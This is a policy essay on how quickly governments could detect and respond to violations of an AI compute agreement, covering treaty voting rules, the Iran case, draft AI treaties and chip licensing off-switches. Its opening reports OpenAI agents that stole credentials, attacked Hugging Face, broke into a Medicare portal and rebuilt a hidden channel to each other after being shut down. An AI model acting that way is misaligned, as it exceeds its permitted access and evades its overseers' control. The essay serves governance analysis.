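Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know whose system it was. OpenAI found the answer more or less by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI presentation, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same.

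OpenAI had also seen an earlier sign on 4 July, when its agents overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. The company revoked the credentials the agents had taken, deleted the messages they had left for one another and repaired the flaw. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend. Inspectors could make the same mistake by replacing the seal on a damaged enclosure without investigating further.

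Some early findings were also wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the corrections Hugging Face made after publishing its technical report on 27 July, including one to the length of the attack. On 30 July it also corrected its account of outsiders' involvement to make clear that the maintainers of a project called ExploitGym had played no part. The outside reviewers' report appeared on 26 August. It ran to 91 pages and covered only one week of events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If governments had waited for that level of detail before acting, the operator in the 50,000-chip example would have gained another 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

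The Medicare case was slower, although OpenAI knew from its own records whose agent it was. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to the government on 10 September. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

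The government added further delays. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. The mailbox also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff read the email on Friday, 11 September, began checking it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency first asked it for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

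OpenAI held the evidence that settled both cases and eventually handed it over. A chip owner would similarly hold much of the evidence about its own chips, and if it had broken the rules, it would have good reason to hand that evidence over more slowly than OpenAI did. In November 2026 the Australian government proposed a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to disclose such incidents rapidly, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

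### Acting before the proof is in

A response can begin before this process ends. Baker and colleagues include precautionary pauses among their options. In an extreme case, the inspecting side could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. In the 50,000-chip example, if someone has the authority to order a shutdown as soon as the inspectors find the damage on day 30, training would stop on day 37 instead of day 61. It would have used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by then, well below the limit.

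The objection to pausing work during an investigation is the time lost to false alarms. With 14 visits a year, a 63% chance of a false alarm at each and a 10-day investigation every time, an honest operator would lose about 89 days of work a year. No government would agree to that. If the pause starts only after a chip has failed a second, independent test, the expected loss is less than a day a year. If one in ten false alarms has a cause that makes the chip fail both tests, the loss is about two weeks a year, which is painful but might be tolerable for an agreement that both sides want. A quick second test on site is therefore very valuable.

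Whether to pause also depends on how much harm a mistake would do in each direction. Let q be the chance that the violation is real, H the harm of letting it continue during the investigation, and C the harm of pausing an honest operator for the same time. Pausing is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)C. If q is 8%, as it is for a visit with at least one flag, H has to be about 12 times C. If q is one in three, H has to be only twice C. Governments will disagree about H, since some think a prohibited model would be a catastrophe and others think the limit is overcautious. They will also suspect each other of raising alarms to slow down a competitor. Cankaya mentions the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

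Inspectors could also take provisional steps that burden an honest operator much less, such as notifying all parties on the first flag and requiring the operator to keep its usage records. Baker and colleagues also suggest applying a penalty in part, or with some probability, when the evidence stays ambiguous, so that a violator cannot build a large breach out of many small, doubtful ones. Heinonen described a similar buildup in Iran. Under the interim deal of 2013, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium should have been below 7.5 tons, but no IAEA report in the following period showed it below that amount.

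A pause also changes the incentive to delay. While the chips are running, a violator gains from each day of dispute. Once they are off, an honest operator loses money, so it will want to produce the repair logs quickly. A dishonest operator can still stall, but its declared chips are no longer training anything. Any chips it has hidden elsewhere would keep running.

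## Deciding on a response

In the 50,000-chip example, the governments take 14 days to choose a response. That figure is a guess, and real procedures range from a 12-hour deadline to no deadline. The time depends on who decides, how many have to agree and how strong the evidence has to be. It also depends on whether the parties set the response in the treaty or have to negotiate one while the chips are running.

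One government acting alone can respond fastest, but other governments will suspect its motives. The permanent staff of a treaty organisation, usually called a technical secretariat, understand the evidence best, though states seldom let them do more than investigate. Serious decisions therefore tend to go to a council of member states, and the response then depends a lot on what happens if the members can't agree.

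### When a council is divided

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention asks states to try first to clear up doubts about compliance among themselves. A state that receives a formal request for clarification has 10 days to answer. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

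The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. An on-site inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51 within 96 hours of the request, so the accused state avoids inspection if 22 members vote against or abstain. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The deadlines are short because the aftershocks and radioactive gases from an underground explosion fade, much as an operator's usage records may disappear after a few days. The treaty has never entered into force, so no council has voted under these rules.

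Even after an inspection is approved, inspectors can wait days to enter. The chemical convention's verification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, requires the organisation's head to give the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. Once the team arrives, the state may negotiate over access for up to 108 hours, and the inspection may last another 84 hours. Negotiation and inspection could together take eight days, during which the operator in the 50,000-chip example would add about 14% of the permitted training total.

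States have been reluctant to use even this procedure. More than two decades after the convention took effect, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as unprecedented. Officials and outside analysts had warned that the provision would stop deterring violations if no state used it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and money set aside to investigate alleged chemical attacks, and the International Peace Institute (2017) estimated that it could send a team in under 24 hours. After the attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, however, security problems kept investigators from the site until 21 April. The organisation's report blaming the Syrian air force came out in January 2023. A standing team shortens the first day or two, a tiny part of the nearly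 five years between the attack and that report.

### Iran from 2003 to 2006

Heinonen's timetable gave the IAEA's Board of Governors a week or two to refer a violation to the UN Security Council. In the 2000s, the Board took more than two and a half years to refer Iran over its undeclared nuclear work. Day 0 in the table is the date of the director-general's first report that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities.

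| Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2003 | The director-general reports Iran's failures to the Board | 0 |
| 12 September 2003 | The Board gives Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully | 98 |
| 26 November 2003 | The Board deplores Iran's breaches but does not refer them | 173 |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance and postpones the referral | 841 |
| 10 January 2006 | Iran removes IAEA seals at its Natanz enrichment site | 949 |
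| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 974 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,296 |

No member of the Board has a veto, and the votes were not close. The finding of non-compliance in September 2005 passed by 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and the referral by 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council, but sets no deadline for the finding or the report. The Board could therefore avoid the word "non-compliance" for two years and then take another four months to send the report.

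Some of this delay was deliberate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the prospect of a referral helped them persuade it to suspend enrichment in late 2003. Iran resumed some related work in 2004, then accepted a wider suspension that November. While Iran's centrifuges were idle, the delay did the other side much less harm than the table suggests. The more harmful delay came after January 2006, when Iran broke the seals in front of inspectors and resumed enrichment research. Detection was immediate, but the first sanctions came 347 days later. By then, Iran had already announced, in April, that it had produced its first low-enriched uranium.

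At the Security Council, Russia and China could veto sanctions and were reluctant to agree to them. The problem is worse if the violator itself has a veto, as the United States and China do. In *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, Koplow (2016) considered this problem for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Such a treaty might have to rely on one state or a self-appointed group to strike the violator, contrary to international law. One possible remedy he raises is for the parties to "contract around" the Council by agreeing beforehand on another way to authorise enforcement.

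Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, a Security Council veto could help restore sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, up to 35 days of dispute talks would follow, and then 30 days at the Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

This "snapback" was automatic only after a state triggered it. Iran exceeded the agreed limit on its uranium stockpile in July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had given up the right. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. The full procedure would take 65 days, a week longer than the operator in the 50,000-chip example needs to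 reach the limit.

### Response clauses in draft AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement for AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

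The draft has several ways to respond, and they differ in who can start them:

- A government that discovers a run above the limit in its own territory has to halt and report it.
- The coalition's technical body can order a pause if monitoring of a permitted run turns up worrying abilities.
- If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are complying, their owner has to switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.
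- The executive council can order a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours.
- A state with "credible evidence" of prohibited work can take protective action on its own, from cyberattacks to military strikes, as a last resort.

A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time the chemical convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action. But the council has no deadline, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese training run, China could block the inspection, the pause and the finding of a violation, and the United States could do the same if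 it were the suspect.

A sister draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under *Article III* of the draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It decides most matters by majority, and it votes on an emergency rule change if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. *Article X* applies the same majority rule to challenge inspections.

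| Procedure | Votes needed to inspect | What it takes to block an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | 31 of 41 members voting against within 12 hours |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 within 96 hours | 22 members opposing or abstaining |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | 8 of 15 | 8 members opposing or abstaining |
| Scher and colleagues | Both members | 1 member |

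A great power is more likely to be caught under the majority rule, but less likely to agree to it. Scher and colleagues expect the strongest states to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests, and they designed the council to reflect who actually controls AI development. A council of two can also decide quickly if both want to act, for instance against a third country. If the United States or China violated the agreement, the other would depend on its own intelligence agencies and on protective action.

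The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the accuser need only show that the development took place, not why. The state that acts also judges whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If the council needs consensus to condemn an action, a member that acted wrongly could block its own condemnation. The draft asks states not to treat measured protective action as provocation, but a country whose data centre has just been bombed may find that hard to accept.

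At the speed in the worked example, 50,000 chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. The deadlines of five days for an explanation and one for access would give them time to perform about ten times that amount, even if the council took no time at all. This may be tolerable because the limit is deliberately low. Ten times the limit is only a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP in the worked example, and the draft relies on continuous monitoring at declared sites, which should shorten the detection delay. But if the danger begins not far above 10^24 FLOP, even these deadlines are too long.

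Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so the others would not have to respond in a hurry. The draft keeps the chips because they are useful and accepts a shorter breakout time. It therefore depends on governments being willing to act quickly.

Much of the technical literature doesn't cover how to decide on a response. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which include some form of kill switch. They regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point, but they don't say what would trigger the shutdown or who would order it. In an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) wanted states to develop and test emergency response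 plans. Testing these plans would at least give negotiators better figures than 14 days.

### A government and a cooperative firm

The last step can take only hours, as a recent case shows. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It did so late that evening, less than seven hours after receiving the order. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

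A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that a single department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). No council voted on it, and Anthropic had no chance to argue its case first. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. Paying customers regained access to Fable 5 before 12 July.

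The seven hours cover only the action step, because the government had learned of the alleged weakness earlier. Anthropic was also subject to American law and had every reason to stay on good terms with its regulator, neither of which would be true of a state training a forbidden model in its own data centres. Even so, the case suggests that a response can take hours when an authority can act alone and the recipient cooperates, though moving that fast may mean acting on evidence that the other side considers flimsy. The order was aimed at foreign users but also cut off American ones, because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them.

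### Automatic triggers and provisional measures

An agreement could make the response automatic, for example by denying a site new usage licences if two independent tests show that somebody has opened its enclosures. In the 50,000-chip example, dropping the 14 days of deliberation would stop the training on day 47 instead of day 61, at about 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit. The violator would have no deliberation period in which to lobby or recruit allies. Iklé worried that the injured state would let the matter drop for the sake of other policies. This would be less of a concern because a government would have to intervene to prevent the response instead of to start it. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) addressed a version of the sceptics' case, that ambiguous evidence and a dislike of confrontation might delay forceful action against Iran.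 It replied that a real dash for a bomb would be too brazen to miss, and that American air strikes could follow within days. This argument is weaker for chips, since a prohibited run can look like a permitted one until it passes the limit.

The obvious objection to an automatic response is that even good tests produce false alarms at honest sites. A person reviewing the alarm could see that a batch of seals was faulty and take no action, but an automatic rule would shut down the site. A saboteur could also easily disable a competitor's data centre by damaging enough enclosures to trigger the rule. And a violator who knows exactly what triggers the response can stay just short of it.

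The response could also escalate if the rules apply to two rivals. Suppose American chips lose their licences because of a false alarm, and Washington suspends Chinese inspections in protest. If blocked inspections also trigger a shutdown, the remaining American chips shut down too, and Washington may well leave the agreement before anyone knows what happened to the seals. States can foresee this, and a government whose banks or hospitals run on AI chips may refuse to sign an agreement that could switch those chips off without a vote. The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft show how much control they expect great powers to demand.

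Few of these objections apply with the same force to measures that governments can reverse. The earlier test for a pause, rearranged, says that the chance of a real violation has to exceed C/(C + H). If letting the violation continue does harm of 10 (H) and a two-week pause costs an honest operator 1 (C), a 9% chance justifies the pause. If destroying the chips costs 100, it takes 91%. A single standard of proof for every response would therefore be either too strict for a pause or too lax for destruction. One possible arrangement is this:

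| Event | What follows automatically | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One test flags an enclosure | Inspectors notify all parties, and the operator has to keep its usage records | A clean second test |
| A second, different test confirms it | The site pauses | An innocent explanation, or a vote by the council |
| The operator refuses access or misses a deadline | The pause continues | Access |
| The council finds a violation | Nothing, as the council chooses the lasting measures | The terms the council sets |

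Under this arrangement, the early steps need no negotiation, and governments still decide on any irreversible step. The pause also makes a slow decision less harmful. The Board of Governors could spend much of 2004 and 2005 talking because Iran had stopped enriching uranium, and an AI council could similarly take three months to decide on sanctions with no further computation on the declared chips.

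It is difficult to decide whether a pause should expire, because a rival could keep an honest country's data centres shut down indefinitely by withholding its vote if there were no expiry date, but a violator could wait out a pause that had one. Scher and colleagues let the head of the technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either member can refuse. If a pause worked the same way, and the operator in the 50,000-chip example stopped on day 39, it could restart from its last checkpoint 30 days later and pass the limit 19 days after that. The snapback solves this by keeping the measure in force when the council is deadlocked. To discourage abuse, the agreement could require an accuser who wants the pause to last more than 30 days to switch off an equal number of its own chips. A government that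 believed its own evidence might accept this condition, while one that only wanted to slow a competitor down would gain nothing from it.

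## Cutting off chips from a distance

Governments could try to stop a violator's chips remotely by sending a signal that switches them off. But the violator controls the building and the network, and may have moved some of the chips to an unknown location. Petrie (2025) writes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a proposal for a built-in off-switch, that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places.

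His design therefore makes the chips stop unless someone keeps giving them permission to run. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. To stop a chip, a government only has to withhold the next permission, and a violator that disconnects its chips from the outside world also cuts them off from new permissions.

### How a chip renews its permission

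The permission is a usage licence. In Petrie's design, many small circuits on the chip, which he calls security blocks, each renew their own licence:

1. The block generates a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the issuer, the body that grants licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
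4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, since last week's licence doesn't match this week's number. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit numbers, even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about one in 10^25. The issuer signs each licence with a secret private key. The block holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so the chip contains no secret that would help anyone forge a licence.

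Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. With thousands of blocks, running the chip without a licence would require getting past most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie would also mix several designs, so that a flaw in one would not unlock the whole chip. One variant uses no cryptography. It reveals part of a stored secret with every licence, so he would renew its licences monthly instead of daily to make the secret last.

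An earlier, simpler plan in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) put the licence check in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so that an update could add it to chips already sold. Each licence was a small signed file that named one chip and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample licence was for 10^15 cycles, which lasts just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Based on Nvidia's documentation, he thought the H100 already had the security features it needed. The weakness was that the whole check sat in one place, and he thought an attacker with expensive equipment might get past it, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design spreads the check across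 the chip, but manufacturers have to build it in from the start.

A licensing scheme can also slow chips down instead of stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal under which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that rate, 50,000 chips do the work of 500. If they slowed down on day 37 of the worked example, the operator would need over five more years to reach the limit. An owner whose licence had lapsed by mistake could still run basic checks. But a state with a million unlicensed chips would keep the equivalent of 10,000 at full speed, as many as the hidden site that would need 289 days to reach the limit.

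### The unexpired allowance

After the issuer refuses renewal, a chip can keep working until its remaining allowance runs out, so the response lag cannot be shorter than that allowance. In the 50,000-chip example, if the issuer refuses renewal on day 30 and the chips have seven days left, training stops on day 37.

The allowance is measured in computation rather than calendar time. Seven days' worth for 50,000 chips is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Running the chips more slowly makes the allowance last longer but doesn't allow any more training. The operator also can't move allowance from idle chips to busy ones, because each licence fits only one block. As long as the licence check works, the issuer knows on the day of the refusal the maximum amount of training the operator can still do.

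The table shows how far the run gets for different licence lengths if the operator received a new licence just before the refusal. The right-hand column assumes the issuer waits out the 10 days of laboratory work and the 14 days of deliberation.

| Licence lasts | Training at the stop if refused on day 30 (FLOP) | Training at the stop if refused on day 54 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.4 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
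| 3 days | 5.7 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.45 × 10^26 |

With 30-day licences, the operator passes the limit even if the issuer refuses renewal on the day of the finding, but the governments can use all 24 days and still act in time if licences last three days.

Short licences make an honest owner more dependent on the issuer. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, each renewing its licence twice a day, which comes to 100 million licences a day for 50,000 chips. Software would have to grant them automatically, and people would step in only to refuse. In the 2025 design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so the owner needs a new licence each time the chip is switched back on, whatever the hour. Meta's Llama run was interrupted eight or nine times a day, which gives an idea of how often this could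 happen, although not every interruption means switching a chip off.

The issuer could instead switch a site from weekly to daily licences as soon as an inspector flagged an enclosure, without anyone first having to accuse the operator of anything. An honest operator would hardly notice, because the renewals would keep coming. In the worked example, the governments would still take until day 54 to decide, but training would stop on day 55 instead of day 61, at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is early enough for the response to be on time.

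Unused licences cause a similar problem. The 2024 design let a chip store several so that it could keep working while it waited for the next. An operator with an extra month of licences stored on day 30 could keep going until day 67 and reach 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. Petrie suggested that the issuer ask for signed proof that a chip had used its old licences before granting more. The random numbers in the later design make it harder to collect licences in advance, though the issuer would still have to turn down owners who asked for renewals faster than their chips could use them.

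### If the tampering reached the licence check

All of this assumes that the licence check still works, but one likely reason for opening the enclosures is to remove it. Refusing a licence then stops only the chips from which the operator failed to remove the check.

Suppose the operator has successfully tampered with 10,000 of the 50,000 chips. The other 40,000 stop on day 37, and the run continues at a fifth of its earlier speed. It needs another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and reaches the limit about 104 days later, on day 141.

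| Chips that keep running after day 37 | Days until the run reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21 |
| 25,000 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 104 |
| 5,000 | 209 |
| 1,000 | 1,043 |

A licence check that fails on one chip in five is therefore still worth having. The 104 days are slightly more than the three months Heinonen expected it would take to confirm a concealed violation in Iran. But the operator will still reach its goal unless the governments also act in that time, for example by cutting the power on site.

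They would also need to know how many chips have ignored the refusal, which they could estimate roughly from the site's electricity meter. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection. Its main drawback is that it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, but that matters less after a refusal, because a site whose chips have all stopped should use very little power for any purpose. Ten thousand H100s still running would draw about 10 megawatts, which would be hard to explain at such a site.

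The location of the check also matters. FlexHEG puts it in the guarantee processor beside the AI chip, inside the sealed enclosure. Ansari thinks this is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks are part of the AI chip itself, so opening the enclosure does not alone disable them. This is an advantage for an agreement based on traces, because a broken seal would show that someone had access to the chip while the chip might still depend on its licence.

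Petrie is fairly cautious about whom the blocks would stop. His main concern is a well-funded group outside government, perhaps with a billion dollars to spend, that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He lists a state openly working on chips it holds as the more ambitious case. That case matters most in a treaty between governments, so it would be unwise to assume that a refusal would stop every chip.

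### Enclosures that disable the chip

The alternative is an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, for example by blowing the chip's fuses. If this works on a chip, the chip stops before it has done any forbidden work, so no one has to detect the tampering, confirm it or decide how to respond.

Such enclosures do not need to be very reliable. If they destroy nine chips out of ten, an operator who opens 50,000 is left with 5,000 and needs about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Even if they destroy only half, the original response on day 61 would come in time.

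The enclosure destroys hardware on the strength of a sensor reading, without the strong proof that such a step would normally need. According to Bloomberg figures that appear in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), trade records valued 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors at about $787 million, or some $45,000 each. At that price, if one enclosure in a thousand misfires each year, an owner of 50,000 chips loses 50 of them, worth about $2.2 million, which is tolerable for a fleet worth over $2 billion. If a cooling failure sets off the enclosures on 5,000 chips in one afternoon, the loss is about $225 million, and the owner will ask who pays. If a licence were wrongly refused instead, the same owner would lose some days of work.

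Petrie's papers suggest a middle course, in which a detector inside a security block could reset the usage allowance to zero when it senses interference. The chip would stop at once, as it would with a blown fuse, but a new licence would make it work again. An honest owner whose sensors had misfired would ask for a new licence, and the issuer could wait for an inspection before granting it. A sudden increase in early renewal requests from one hall would also alert the issuer long before the next scheduled visit. Unlike a blown fuse, this method works only if the licence check survives the interference.

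### Who holds the keys

Whoever can withhold licences can stop a country's AI industry. Much of the opposition to licensing concerns how that power could go wrong.

A thief who stole the issuer's private key could sign unlimited licences, and the issuer could not replace the key on chips already in use because the factory fixes the matching public key in their circuits. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specially protected hardware, requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If the operator's 50,000 chips came in equal numbers from five batches, one stolen key would free 10,000 of them, which again gives the 104 days above. If someone instead destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depend on it would stop permanently. To prevent this, Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, though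 each backup would also need guarding.

The issuer might also abuse its power. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because a single body with this power would have leverage that many states would not accept. Ansari adds that proposals to divide the power among several governments exist only in outline. The basic choice is how many signatures a licence needs. With five signatories, it works out as follows:

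| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures on a licence makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for one government to shut down another's chips. With only two signatories, such as the United States and China, neither possible requirement works well. If a licence needs both signatures, either country can switch off the other's data centres whenever it likes. If it needs only one, neither can stop the other, because the accused country can sign its own licences. Adding a third signatory and requiring two of the three signatures would avoid this problem, but the third party would then decide every dispute between the two countries, and both would have to trust it.

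A more ordinary risk is stopping a chip by mistake. A broken cable could prevent renewal, or a fault in the blocks could stop a chip that has a valid licence. For the cable, Petrie suggests emergency routes, such as satellite links or carrying the data on a storage device, and licences that last for days, though these also give a violator more time. For faulty blocks, he relies on the testing that chipmakers already do for other circuits. Because each licence covers one chip, an issuer can refuse licences to one hall and continue to supply the hospital system next door. Anthropic had no quick way to be this selective when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users.

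Buyers may prefer chips without such a mechanism. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for strict export rules on satellites in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He expects something similar if Congress requires security mechanisms in AI chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This is a good argument against a licensing law that binds only American companies, but it is weaker against a treaty that also covers Chinese manufacturers, because buyers would have few unlicensed chips to turn to. Manufacturers also have an incentive to adopt licensing, as Petrie noted in 2024, since it might let them sell to customers that export rules would otherwise bar.

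Each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes per chip out of the data centre, or about 500 megabytes for 50,000 chips. Petrie accepts that this may trouble owners who keep their data centres off the internet to prevent leaks. He also says that outsiders could trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of their design and manufacture and of how the keys get onto the chips.

### Nvidia and the kill switch

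The best-known opponent is Nvidia, whose chief security officer argued in an August 2025 company blog post that building back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". The company's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The objection is strongest against a chip that obeys a remote command to shut down, since anyone who learned to imitate the command could use it. A licensed chip has no such command, but a hacker could still stop it by blocking renewals or destroying the keys, and that could affect a great many chips at once. The owner would have until the allowance ran out to find another way to reach the issuer. A licence check is also not a back door in the usual sense if the owner knows about it and outside experts can examine it. Nvidia's warning does not show that licensing is unworkable, but it is a good reason to protect the issuer heavily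 and to avoid very short licences.

Nvidia's technical claims about chip controls have also shifted, at least on the related question of whether chips can be tracked. Freedom Bunker reports that former congressional staff members told Semafor the company had said in 2025 that tracking couldn't be done. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Finding a chip is much easier than stopping one, so this is only modest evidence about licensing.

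### What exists in late 2026

Some components of a licensing scheme already exist. The H100 starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can prove its identity to a remote computer. It also has counters that record how much work it does, though Ansari notes that Nvidia built these to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. In April 2026, Ansari classed embedded off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus four years for wide deployment. On that schedule, a project that began today would cover most chips between 2032 and 2034.

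Nvidia now tracks some of its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten assume exist. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers that don't comply. Neither report mentions a way to switch a chip off.

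American law has no licensing requirement of this sort either. The nearest bill is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could satisfy this requirement. As of 1 December, Congress was still negotiating whether to include this and related bills in the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two days later, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee came out in favour, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

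The Act's supporters have stressed that it contains no kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill and predates the committee's version, quotes Nvidia's slogan and replies that the fund doesn't want such things either. Foster originally planned to go further, telling Reuters in 2025 that his bill would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to introduce a separate bill next year that would make advanced chips verify a licence before they operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

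US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing can cut off new supplies, but it can't disable any chips that have already been smuggled.

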